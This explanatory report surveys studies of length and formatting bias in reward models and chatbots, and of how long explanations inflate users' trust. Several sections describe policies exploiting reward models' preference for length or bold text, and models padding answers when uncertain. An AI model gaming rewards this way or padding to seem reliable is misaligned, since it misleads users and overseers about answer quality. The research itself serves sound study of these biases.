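| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same band. When a stronger penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, the figure was 15%. The Stack answers were already near the maximum length, so they could not get much longer.

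The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, which reflects poorly on the learned reward. The judges were OpenAI models, and any preference they had for long answers may explain part of this result but not all of it. Singhal and colleagues also took eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained for length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%, so training for length had evidently improved something else too.

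They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model was responsible. Repetitive filler would have moved the policy far from that model, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward added little to what a length target and a penalty could achieve, not that RLHF only makes answers longer.

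The last two rows of the table show that raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the rewards followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair and found that it hardly learned to tell most pairs apart. In most of the pairs where it had high confidence, the longer answer was the preferred one. When it was confident but wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. This fits the invented example, in which the model uses length as a proxy for content it doesn't detect.

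When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Imbalance in the choices is therefore one cause, but not the only one. They also trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers. Its scores fell as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers, perhaps because a brief refusal is usually harmless. This suggests that whether reinforcement learning produces longer answers depends on what the reward model scores highly.

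Direct preference optimisation also lengthened the answers on all three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. The models were small by today's standards, and developers have since trained some reward models to have no length bias.

### From a few biased pairs to a formatted model

Layout preferences can reach a model in the same way. Zhang and colleagues first compared preferred and rejected answers in existing data. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks or a compliant opening such as "Sure", and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

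The formatted answers may simply have been better. For a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues used 200 pairs per pattern in which the two versions differed only in whether they had the pattern, but they gave these pairs only to models, not to people. The table shows how often, in percent, each model preferred the version with the pattern; 50 means no preference.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
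|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic (LLM judge) | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 (compares two answers) | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.8 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM (reward model) | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |
| ArmoRM (reward model with several scores) | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
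| Zephyr-Beta (trained with DPO) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 58.0 |

Most of these models strongly favoured bold type, but they differed sharply on emojis. Zhang and colleagues link the differences to training data. Zephyr-Beta, for example, was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers on specific qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The preferred answers in that dataset were only slightly more formatted than the rejected ones, and Zephyr-Beta had no preference for lists and a mild preference against bold.

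Formatting can also change which answer a model prefers. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about the length of a 60-metre building's shadow and preferred answer B. When Zhang and colleagues put some of answer A in bold, GPT-4 preferred A. Both answers gave the same length, but B set out the mathematics a little more rigorously.

To test whether training data could cause such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing the pattern under study from UltraFeedback. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one, and trained a reward model on the mixture. The reward model chose the version with a list 51.0% of the time with no added pairs, 71.5% of the time with 0.14% added (about 100 pairs at most), and 77.5% of the time with 0.7% added. Bold type needed more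 examples to have a large effect. The preference for bold was 57.5% with no added pairs, 61.0% with 0.14% added, and 88.0% with 0.7% added.

This is the clearest evidence that preference data can create a layout bias, because only the data changed. But the added pairs were unusually well suited to teaching that bias, since the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting, and the test used pairs of the same kind. In ordinary data, a formatted answer usually differs from its rival in many other ways, so the same number of examples would probably have less effect. The reward model also started out as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used lists and bold type heavily, so a small amount of added data may have been enough to produce the bias.

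Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies. Direct preference optimisation made Llama-3-8B-Instruct use more bold type and lists with every reward model they tried, including the one trained without any formatted examples. The increase was greater when the policy generated new answers throughout training and the reward model scored them. One round of this on 20,000 prompts changed the formatting about as much as ordinary training on 60,000, since training could reinforce whichever formatting scored well in the new answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise traces biases in reward models to features that are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

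### Long answers on purpose

Some models are long-winded by design. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an assistant called Dromedary from an untuned model, using fewer than 300 lines of human-written examples and rules. In early tests, they thought its answers were shorter than users expected, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without answering the question.

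The final training stage, called verbose cloning, taught the model to give detailed answers without being told to. The researchers first prompted the model to be talkative and collected its answers to a large set of machine-written questions. They then trained the original model on the same questions and answers without the prompt. This technique, known as context distillation, makes the effect of an instruction persist after the instruction is removed.

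Dromedary's training used no reward model and no human choices between answers, so neither can explain why its answers are long. Its developers decided that users wanted more detail and trained the model to provide it. They may have been right about the users, but a model trained this way will give long answers even when someone needs only a date or a name.

Supervised examples can make a model wordy in other ways. In *DeReason* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, a model that had learned from worked examples began reinforcement learning with about 4,200 tokens in its high-scoring answers, and reinforcement learning cut that to about 3,000. The untuned model started at about 1,200. The supervised stage therefore added the length, and reinforcement learning removed some of it. However, the reward came from checking answers rather than from human preferences, and a long chain of reasoning is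 different from a padded reply.

### Did models have the habit before tuning?

The experiments so far show that training on preferences or examples can make a model write longer answers or use more formatting. They don't rule out that the model already had these tendencies. Much of the web text used in pretraining is already in Markdown.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) argues that the habit of structuring text begins in the training data. Sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow use Markdown, and developers who select high-quality text for training will select a lot of it. On this account, a model learns to use headings and lists, and raters who like well-organised answers then strengthen the habit. Freeburg's main interest is the long dash, which supposedly survives requests for plain prose because it is both ordinary punctuation and a way to divide up text.

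The account is plausible but partly conjecture. Freeburg did not measure how much Markdown the training data contained, and admits that the theory is hard to disprove. It can explain a model that uses many long dashes by assuming that tuning amplified the habit, and a model that uses none by assuming that tuning suppressed it.

Freeburg made one comparison of a model before and after tuning, and the tuned version used less formatting, contrary to the usual expectation. The untuned Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 Markdown features in ten essays, and the tuned version produced 5. But ten essays is a very small sample, and the tuned model used about three and a half times as much Markdown per word in another of Freeburg's experiments.

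Llama 3.1 8B may also be an unusual case. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features of style, including headings and lists, in the output of four models before and after tuning, and compared their frequency with human text. The figures are averages across the features, where 1 would match human writing:

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
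| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

The untuned models already used these features much more than people do. Mahapatra suggests that this is because the models were asked for explanations, and explanatory text has more headings and lists than the average web page. If so, genre accounts for some of the excess.

Mahapatra's conclusion that tuning doesn't make the problem worse is too strong. None of the changes after tuning was statistically significant, but a test this small could easily miss a real effect, and the average more than doubled in three of the four models. Headings also dominate the averages, which makes them a poor measure of the other 23 features. OLMo's tuned version used headings about two thousand times as often as they appear in human text.

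Tuning seems to give each model its own way of formatting. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to tell which model had written a text from its Markdown alone. The classifier worked well for tuned models but did hardly better than guessing for untuned ones. When Freeburg asked tuned models for essays, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 used about six Markdown features per 1,000 words, while GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3-70B used none. Developers' choices probably explain much of this variation, since the companies' web data is unlikely to differ that much.

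All of these comparisons concern how models write. There is less evidence on how they judge or read, and research on other biases is mixed on whether they come from pretraining or later tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traced models' cognitive biases, such as human-like errors in decision-making, mainly to pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that untuned models almost never followed misleading cues, such as a suggested wrong answer, that swayed tuned models. Reward models may also inherit biases from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different values even when the preference data and the tuning were identical. A preference for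 length could be inherited in the same way, and pretraining could also make models trust prose over tables, but a study of values doesn't establish either.

The evidence that tuning causes the preference is therefore strongest for the length of what models write. Singhal and colleagues found that tuning more than doubled the length of answers on WebGPT. Tuning can also clearly create or strengthen a preference for structured layout, but untuned models already format more than people do, and some developers' tuning reduces that preference.

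Comparing models before and after tuning is also becoming less informative, because "untuned" models now learn partly from tuned ones. Alibaba's developers used tuned Qwen2 models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. If such a model favors headings and long explanations before tuning, that preference may come from an earlier model's tuning.

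## Has it made chatbot answers longer, and at what cost to accuracy?

Chatbots often write far more than a question needs, but the evidence that newer ones are wordier than older ones is weak. Longer answers tend to be somewhat less accurate. When researchers asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, the share of unsupported claims rose by a few percentage points.

### How long should the answer have been?

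Measuring excess length requires first deciding how long an answer should be. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) did this for the 304 English prompts in their benchmark, YapBench. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that a typical user would still find correct, clear and sufficient. They revised or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what that answer was.

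In 60 of the prompts the message is empty or unclear, such as a row of dots or the words "fix this", and the ideal reply is usually a brief request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*. The other 118 ask for one line of code, such as a command that counts the lines in a file. The score for each prompt is:

excess = max(0, length of the answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

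Both lengths are counted in characters, excluding Markdown symbols. For a prompt about which planet is the largest in the solar system, the shortest sufficient answer is "Jupiter", which has 7 characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with only that word, so its excess was 0. The reply "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50 characters, an excess of 43. DeepSeek-v3.2 wrote that much, then added four bullet points about Jupiter's size, mass, type and famous storm, and a 104-character closing sentence that repeated the answer. The extra facts were correct and some users might enjoy them, but they weren't needed to answer the question.

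A model's overall score is the average of its median excess on the three kinds of prompt. The table shows five of the ten least wordy models:

| Model | Unclear messages | Single facts | One line of code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

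Excess length varied about tenfold across the 76 models. A model could also be terse on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 had the lowest excess on factual questions, at 8.5 characters, but was not among the ten least wordy models overall.

The benchmark's standard is strict. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median excess on factual questions is 36 characters, which a model can reach just by answering in a full sentence, and few people would call that verbose. The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct, because Borisov and colleagues chose tasks that almost any tuned model can do.

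Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in wordiness. If there were no trend, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. The least wordy model dates from 2023, and GPT-5.2, one of the newest, was among the ten least wordy.

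Borisov and colleagues also queried the models without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The chatbots most people use have system prompts, which can make answers longer or shorter.

### How much of this comes from biased rewards?

Singhal and colleagues showed that a reward that favours length can make small models write more, and direct preference optimisation also lengthened the answers of the TÜLU 2 models. The same process may explain the length of ChatGPT's or Claude's answers, but this is only an inference. YapBench covers only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training made them wordy, and outsiders can't examine the rewards that commercial developers use.

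Other kinds of training can have the same effect. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen and Llama models on the same 5,000 prompts in several ways, including imitation of reference answers, reinforcement learning with a reward model, and reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward. BLEU is a formula from machine translation that measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference.

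The models that imitated reference answers wrote the wordiest and most repetitive text, while the models trained against the reward model used the most Markdown. On a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, the reward model agreed with the human choice 76.7% of the time, and always picking the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time, so training against the reward model might have been expected to produce the longest answers. A limit of 512 tokens per answer during that training may have kept the answers from growing.

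Reinforcement learning also exaggerated a habit that the reward did not obviously favour. The smaller Qwen model trained with BLEU as the reward began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the reference answers contained the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that the training amplified a slight tendency from pretraining. If so, some of a chatbot's filler may have little to do with what raters liked.

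Researchers could test the link more directly by running YapBench on copies of an open model from each stage of its training. If excess length jumped at the preference-training stage, but not when the reward didn't depend on length, that would be much stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models.

### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

A model may also write more when it is unsure of the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied what they call verbosity compensation, in which a model asked for a concise answer gives one that could be shorter without losing information. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, told the models to reply with a single phrase if possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. For example, when asked how large a dataset was, one model replied "It is very large"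 instead of giving the number, 3029.

GPT-4o was verbose on 29% of questions on average, and on 50% of those about books and film scripts. To compare accuracy, the researchers used recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply:

gap = average recall of concise replies − average recall of verbose replies

On questions about research papers, Llama-3-70B's recall was 55.8% when its replies were concise and 28.2% when they were verbose, a gap of 27.6 points. The average gap across all models and datasets was 12 points, and concise replies did better in 63 of the 70 combinations. One exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did 9 points better when verbose on the book and film questions. Adding words to a reply can never lower its recall, so the measure, if anything, favours verbose replies.

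The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models. For the three open models, they used how low a probability each model assigned to its own words, and for the closed one, how much its replies varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly. In all four, uncertainty rose with the length of the reply. The researchers suggest that when no informative word stands out as a likely start, the model begins with a safe but uninformative one and then needs more words to finish the sentence.

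A hard question can make a reply both longer and less accurate, so these results don't show that wordiness causes errors. They also cover replies as short as four words, which are very different from padded essays. Still, wordiness can be a useful warning sign. When Zhang, Das and Zhang passed Mistral-7B's verbose replies on to GPT-4o, only 16% of the final replies were verbose, a smaller share than when GPT-4o answered every question itself.

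### Telling large models to be brief

A better way to test whether length causes errors is to change the length and see whether accuracy changes. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tried this on problems where large models do worse than small ones. To find such problems, Hakim first gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate than models with 70 billion or more.

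Hakim suspected that the large models were making mistakes by elaborating too much. To test this, Hakim gave seven models, four of them large, the 115 problems with three prompts: the ordinary prompt, one asking for a brief answer (for instance, under 50 words for mathematics), and one asking for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Large models' median length | Large models' accuracy | Small models' accuracy |
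|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 197 tokens | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Brief | 78 tokens | 66.5% | 81.3% |
| Answer only | 57 tokens | 61.7% | 69.5% |

Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and barely changed that of the small models. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics problems and on one of the two sets of science problems.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of brevity. Hakim selected the problems because large models had done badly on them with the ordinary prompt. Some of those failures would have come from quirks of its wording, so almost any new prompt would have helped. The experiment also left out the other 92% of problems, where asking for brevity might have lowered accuracy. Hakim notes that the large models in this experiment were unusually prone to overelaborate, and treats the reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

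Another problem is that the brief prompt changed more than the length of the answers. For multiple-choice problems, the ordinary prompt contained the question and the word "Answer:" but did not ask for a letter, and the scoring software marked an answer wrong if it found no letter. The brief prompt asked for the letter and one sentence of explanation, so it may have made correct answers easier for the software to recognise. The software read 98.5% of a random sample of 200 answers correctly, but its mistakes could be concentrated in the few problems that large models appeared to fail.

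The yes-or-no reading questions fit this explanation. Their ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt didn't narrow the gap between large and small models. Hakim attributes this to the questions needing more elaboration, because the answer depends on several sentences of a passage. A prompt that asked for a letter without limiting the length would help distinguish the two explanations.

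Hakim suggests that RLHF may have made large models verbose, and writes that verbosity differs more among tuned models than among base (untuned) ones. The paper gives no figures for that comparison. It labels only five of the 31 models as base models, and only one of those, Llama 3 70B, also appears in a tuned version. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that long answers can hurt accuracy, but very little about why large models write them.

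### More words, more errors

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, avoided selecting questions by their results. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. An automated system split each answer into single facts and looked for support for each one on Wikipedia, then in Google search results if it found none. Factual precision is the share of facts it found support for.

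In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Suppose every 100 words of biography contain 20 facts. The short biography then has 20 facts, with about one wrong, and the long one has 100, with nine or ten wrong. The 80 extra facts have an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly double the short version's 5.5%. But the long biography also has about 90 correct facts instead of 19, so someone who wants detail may reasonably prefer it.

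Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline on the biographies. The first was that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, they put an error in the opening sentence, such as a false date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after a correct opening. An error made the next fact slightly more likely to be wrong, but the effect didn't last.

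The second hypothesis was that a model becomes less accurate as the text it has already written gets longer. GPT-4o wrote about a person's early or personal life at various lengths, then wrote a 200-word section on their career. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5% however long the earlier section was.

The third explanation was that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. A test of this compared 400 words on one topic from a person's life with 400 words split equally between two topics. The answers were combined so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when GPT-4o split its words between topics. For early and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. This supports the third explanation, although nobody can directly observe which facts the model has learned well.

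Some of the decline may come from the fact-checking. The system counted a fact as wrong if it found no support, and longer biographies contain more obscure details, which are harder to confirm. Its verdicts matched human checkers' for 89% of facts, so its errors could be larger than the four-point decline it measured. The study also tested only one model.

The effect on accuracy depends on what the extra words contain. Repeating a correct answer wastes the reader's time but adds no false facts. A model is more likely to introduce errors when it adds new details to reach a certain length. Those details may also make the answer more appealing to LLM judges, which tend to favour text that seems substantial.

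### Reasoning that users don't see

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. This reasoning serves a different purpose from a long answer, and a model can reason at length and still answer in one word. Sun, Wang and colleagues note in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* that thinking before answering makes models much more accurate but requires extra computation.

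YapBench counts only the answer the user sees, and GPT-5.2 scored 86.8 without its reasoning mode and 89.8 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Models without hidden reasoning have to work through the problem in their answer. This may be why the large models in Hakim's study did about five points worse when they had to give only the answer than when they could include brief working.

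*The Virtues of Brevity* reports that when a model solves the same problem several times, choosing the shortest solution works very well. The proposed explanation is that models are concise when they are confident and verbose when they are overthinking. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* also links length to uncertainty, but it concerns padding in the answer rather than reasoning.

### What developers do about length and layout

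OpenAI gives developers separate controls for the length of an answer and the amount of reasoning behind it. Its *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a verbosity setting with three levels. Low produces terse answers, medium is the default, and high is meant for uses such as teaching and audits. The setting is a hint to the model rather than a word limit. Another setting, documented in OpenAI's 2026 programming reference, controls how much the model reasons, with values from "none" to "max".

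Developers also write general rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the first version, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI told models to "be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". In February 2025 it added a chapter on style, with default guidance on formatting such as bullet points and code snippets. A model may not follow such rules if its training rewards something else.

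A system prompt can target a particular habit. Chang and colleagues quote one from July 2024 in which Anthropic told Claude not to start responses with "Certainly". A system prompt is quick to change and needs no retraining, but it leaves the underlying tendency in the model.

OpenAI has also replaced ChatGPT's default model with a less wordy one. On May 5, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) promised "clearer, more concise answers". According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the model was meant to match its answers to "the scale of the task" and avoid cluttered formatting when people asked for casual advice.

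eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's New Default Model* reports that the new model's answers have 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines, while heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* gives about 26% and 36%. Either way, a single update made the answers more than a quarter shorter, so developers partly decide how long a chatbot's answers are.

The first cut was evidently not enough, because a few weeks later OpenAI adjusted the model again to produce "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* also describes fewer long bulleted lists.

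According to OpenAI, as quoted by eWeek, the model also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims after the May update in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A shorter answer has fewer claims to get wrong, so some of that reduction could come from brevity. But the new model also did much better on a mathematics test, so it had improved in other ways.

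## Do people trust long and polished answers more than they should?

People sometimes do trust these answers too much, and the clearest evidence concerns length. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in a model's answer when it came with a longer explanation, even though the answer was the same and the extra text didn't help them spot wrong answers. A warm or chatty tone can also lead people to accept false claims. There is much less evidence on layout. In a November 2026 study, readers didn't trust LinkedIn posts more after AI had made them longer and split them into more paragraphs.

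### The same answer with a longer explanation

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, while GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions.

Few participants knew enough to check the answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

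In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations as the models would normally write them. The other 179 took part in a second experiment, which combined three lengths with three stated levels of certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty, with no reasons.

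The models chose their answers before writing any explanation, and each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine versions. The length of an explanation therefore did not indicate whether the answer was right.

People were most confident after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident after a bare statement. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference.

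Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the extra text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They paired every right answer with every wrong one and measured how often people had been more confident in the right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the data were about four times more likely if there was no real difference than if there was one. Long explanations had made people more confident in both right and wrong answers.

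Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. They cite a similar finding by Goldberg and colleagues (2023) that people rated longer peer reviews as more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same.

Length may not explain all of the effect. The bare statement gave no reasons, and in ordinary life a person who can give a reason is more likely to be right. Comparing long explanations with short ones isolates length better, but those explanations differed in content too. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the model answered A, velocity. The short "not sure" explanation doubted A and then named D as the correct answer, so anyone who lost confidence in A after reading it was responding to its content.

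### How large is the calibration gap?

To measure the calibration gap over many answers, Steyvers and colleagues first compare each kind of confidence, the readers' and the model's, with the truth. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its readers are 95% confident in 40 of the answers, of which 24 (60%) are right, and 70% confident in the other 60, of which 36 (60%) are right. Their calibration error is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.20. The model assigns a probability of 80% to 50 of its answers, of which 38 (76%) are right, and 50% to the other 50, of which 22 (44%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.05. The calibration gap is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

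The readers in this example also can't tell good answers from bad, since they are right to trust 60% of the answers in each bin. The model does better because its higher-confidence answers are right more often.

The real results for GPT-3.5 looked much like this. In the table, lower calibration errors and higher discrimination scores, which run from 0.5 to 1, are better. The last column shows the effect of a remedy that matched the explanation's wording to the model's confidence.

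| Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

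With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5, 0.137 for PaLM 2 and only 0.024 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure makes people's judgment look better than it was, because the formula doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident about its trivia answers, while a good part of its readers' error came from overconfidence.

The way Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in daily use. They wanted a range of easy and hard questions for each model, so they picked more of the ones it answered with low confidence. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected about 85% from experience would have seemed too trusting. This doesn't affect the comparison between long and short explanations, which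 used the same questions.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The models' internal confidence predicted their accuracy much better than people's confidence did, so Steyvers and colleagues looked for a way to convey it in the explanations. Under their rule for GPT-3.5, an explanation should include "not sure" when the model's confidence is 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above that. The other two models had slightly different cut-offs.

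They went back to the second experiment, where the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, and kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. This simulates what readers would have thought if the wording had always matched the model's confidence, but they did not test matched explanations on a new group of people. Calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models.

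Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which makes the result look better than it should. For GPT-3.5, they also report an average calibration error of 0.203 and an average discrimination score of 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried. With these averages, a little over half of the improvement in each measure remains.

Two-thirds of the explanations in the second experiment were short or bare, so shorter text alone, rather than the matching, could have reduced people's overconfidence. A further experiment with 81 people makes this unlikely. In it, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, with no instruction to change the length, and matching again improved both measures.

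People became better at judging how confident to be in the model's answers, but their own answers did not improve. On the exam questions, they could now tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but they didn't know the right answer themselves. The benefit would be greater for someone who could look up the doubtful answers or ask an expert.

Steyvers says in the university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025) that these tools can be trained to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. The experiments used prompts rather than training. Each explanation required two prompts, one to get the answer and the model's confidence and another to write the explanation. The method also depends on the model's confidence being a good predictor of whether its answer is right.

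Displaying a model's confidence may also affect trust. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults AI-written search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some versions used coloured highlighting to mark how confident the model was in each passage. Highlighting made people trust the results less, whether it marked only low-confidence passages in orange or also marked high-confidence ones in green. No version used green alone, so the orange highlighting may explain the whole drop. Even so, adding confidence labels could lower trust in accurate text as well as inaccurate text.

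### LinkedIn posts that AI had lengthened

The best evidence against a general preference for longer, tidier text comes from social media. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, took six real posts from before 2020, when their authors could not have used ChatGPT. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small open model Gemma 3 4B, rewrote each post in response to four prompts:

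- refine the post
- refine it to fit LinkedIn
- refine it to fit LinkedIn without sounding like AI
- refine it to fit LinkedIn and add one new idea

Each of the 214 participants rated one original post and three rewritten ones. No participant saw two versions of the same post or knew that AI was involved. Trust was the average of four ratings from 1 to 5, on questions such as whether the author seemed honest and knew the topic.

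The rewritten posts averaged 41.7% more words and 91.8% more paragraphs, but trust rose by only 0.016 points. The 95% confidence interval was −0.093 to +0.125, so an average increase of more than about an eighth of a point is unlikely.

This is good evidence that asking AI to polish a post doesn't automatically make people trust it more, but it is a weaker test of length because the posts grew by very different amounts. The reported effect size implies that the standard deviation of the change in word count was about 107 percentage points, so a few posts must have grown enormously and many others hardly at all. The shortest original, which was two sentences long, changed the most. The "refine" prompt changed eight measures of the text by about 10% on average, compared with 56% for the prompt that asked for a new idea.

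The more heavily rewritten posts earned more trust. Compared with the plain prompt, trust was 0.20 points higher when the prompt asked for a post to fit LinkedIn and 0.23 points higher when it also asked for a new idea. Readers also trusted Claude's versions 0.18 points more than Gemma's, and Claude had changed the posts more. Length or polish may have contributed to these differences, but better wording or more interesting content may have too.

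The added idea is the most worrying case. Readers found posts with an added idea more trustworthy than lightly edited ones, although the posts offered no better evidence. Readers had no way to know that the model had made the idea up and that the post's author had not checked it.

When Joos and colleagues asked participants what they had based their ratings on, 96% named content, 61% formatting and only 26% length. But people don't always know what influences them, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study might have given similar answers.

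Differences in length and task may explain why the two studies disagree. Steyvers and colleagues' longest explanations had seven to thirteen times as many words as the bare statements, a far bigger change than the other study's 42%. Their participants also had to judge whether an answer was correct, often on an unfamiliar subject and with little to go on besides the explanation. A reader of a LinkedIn post is judging a person's honesty and expertise, and the post's length may not seem relevant to either.

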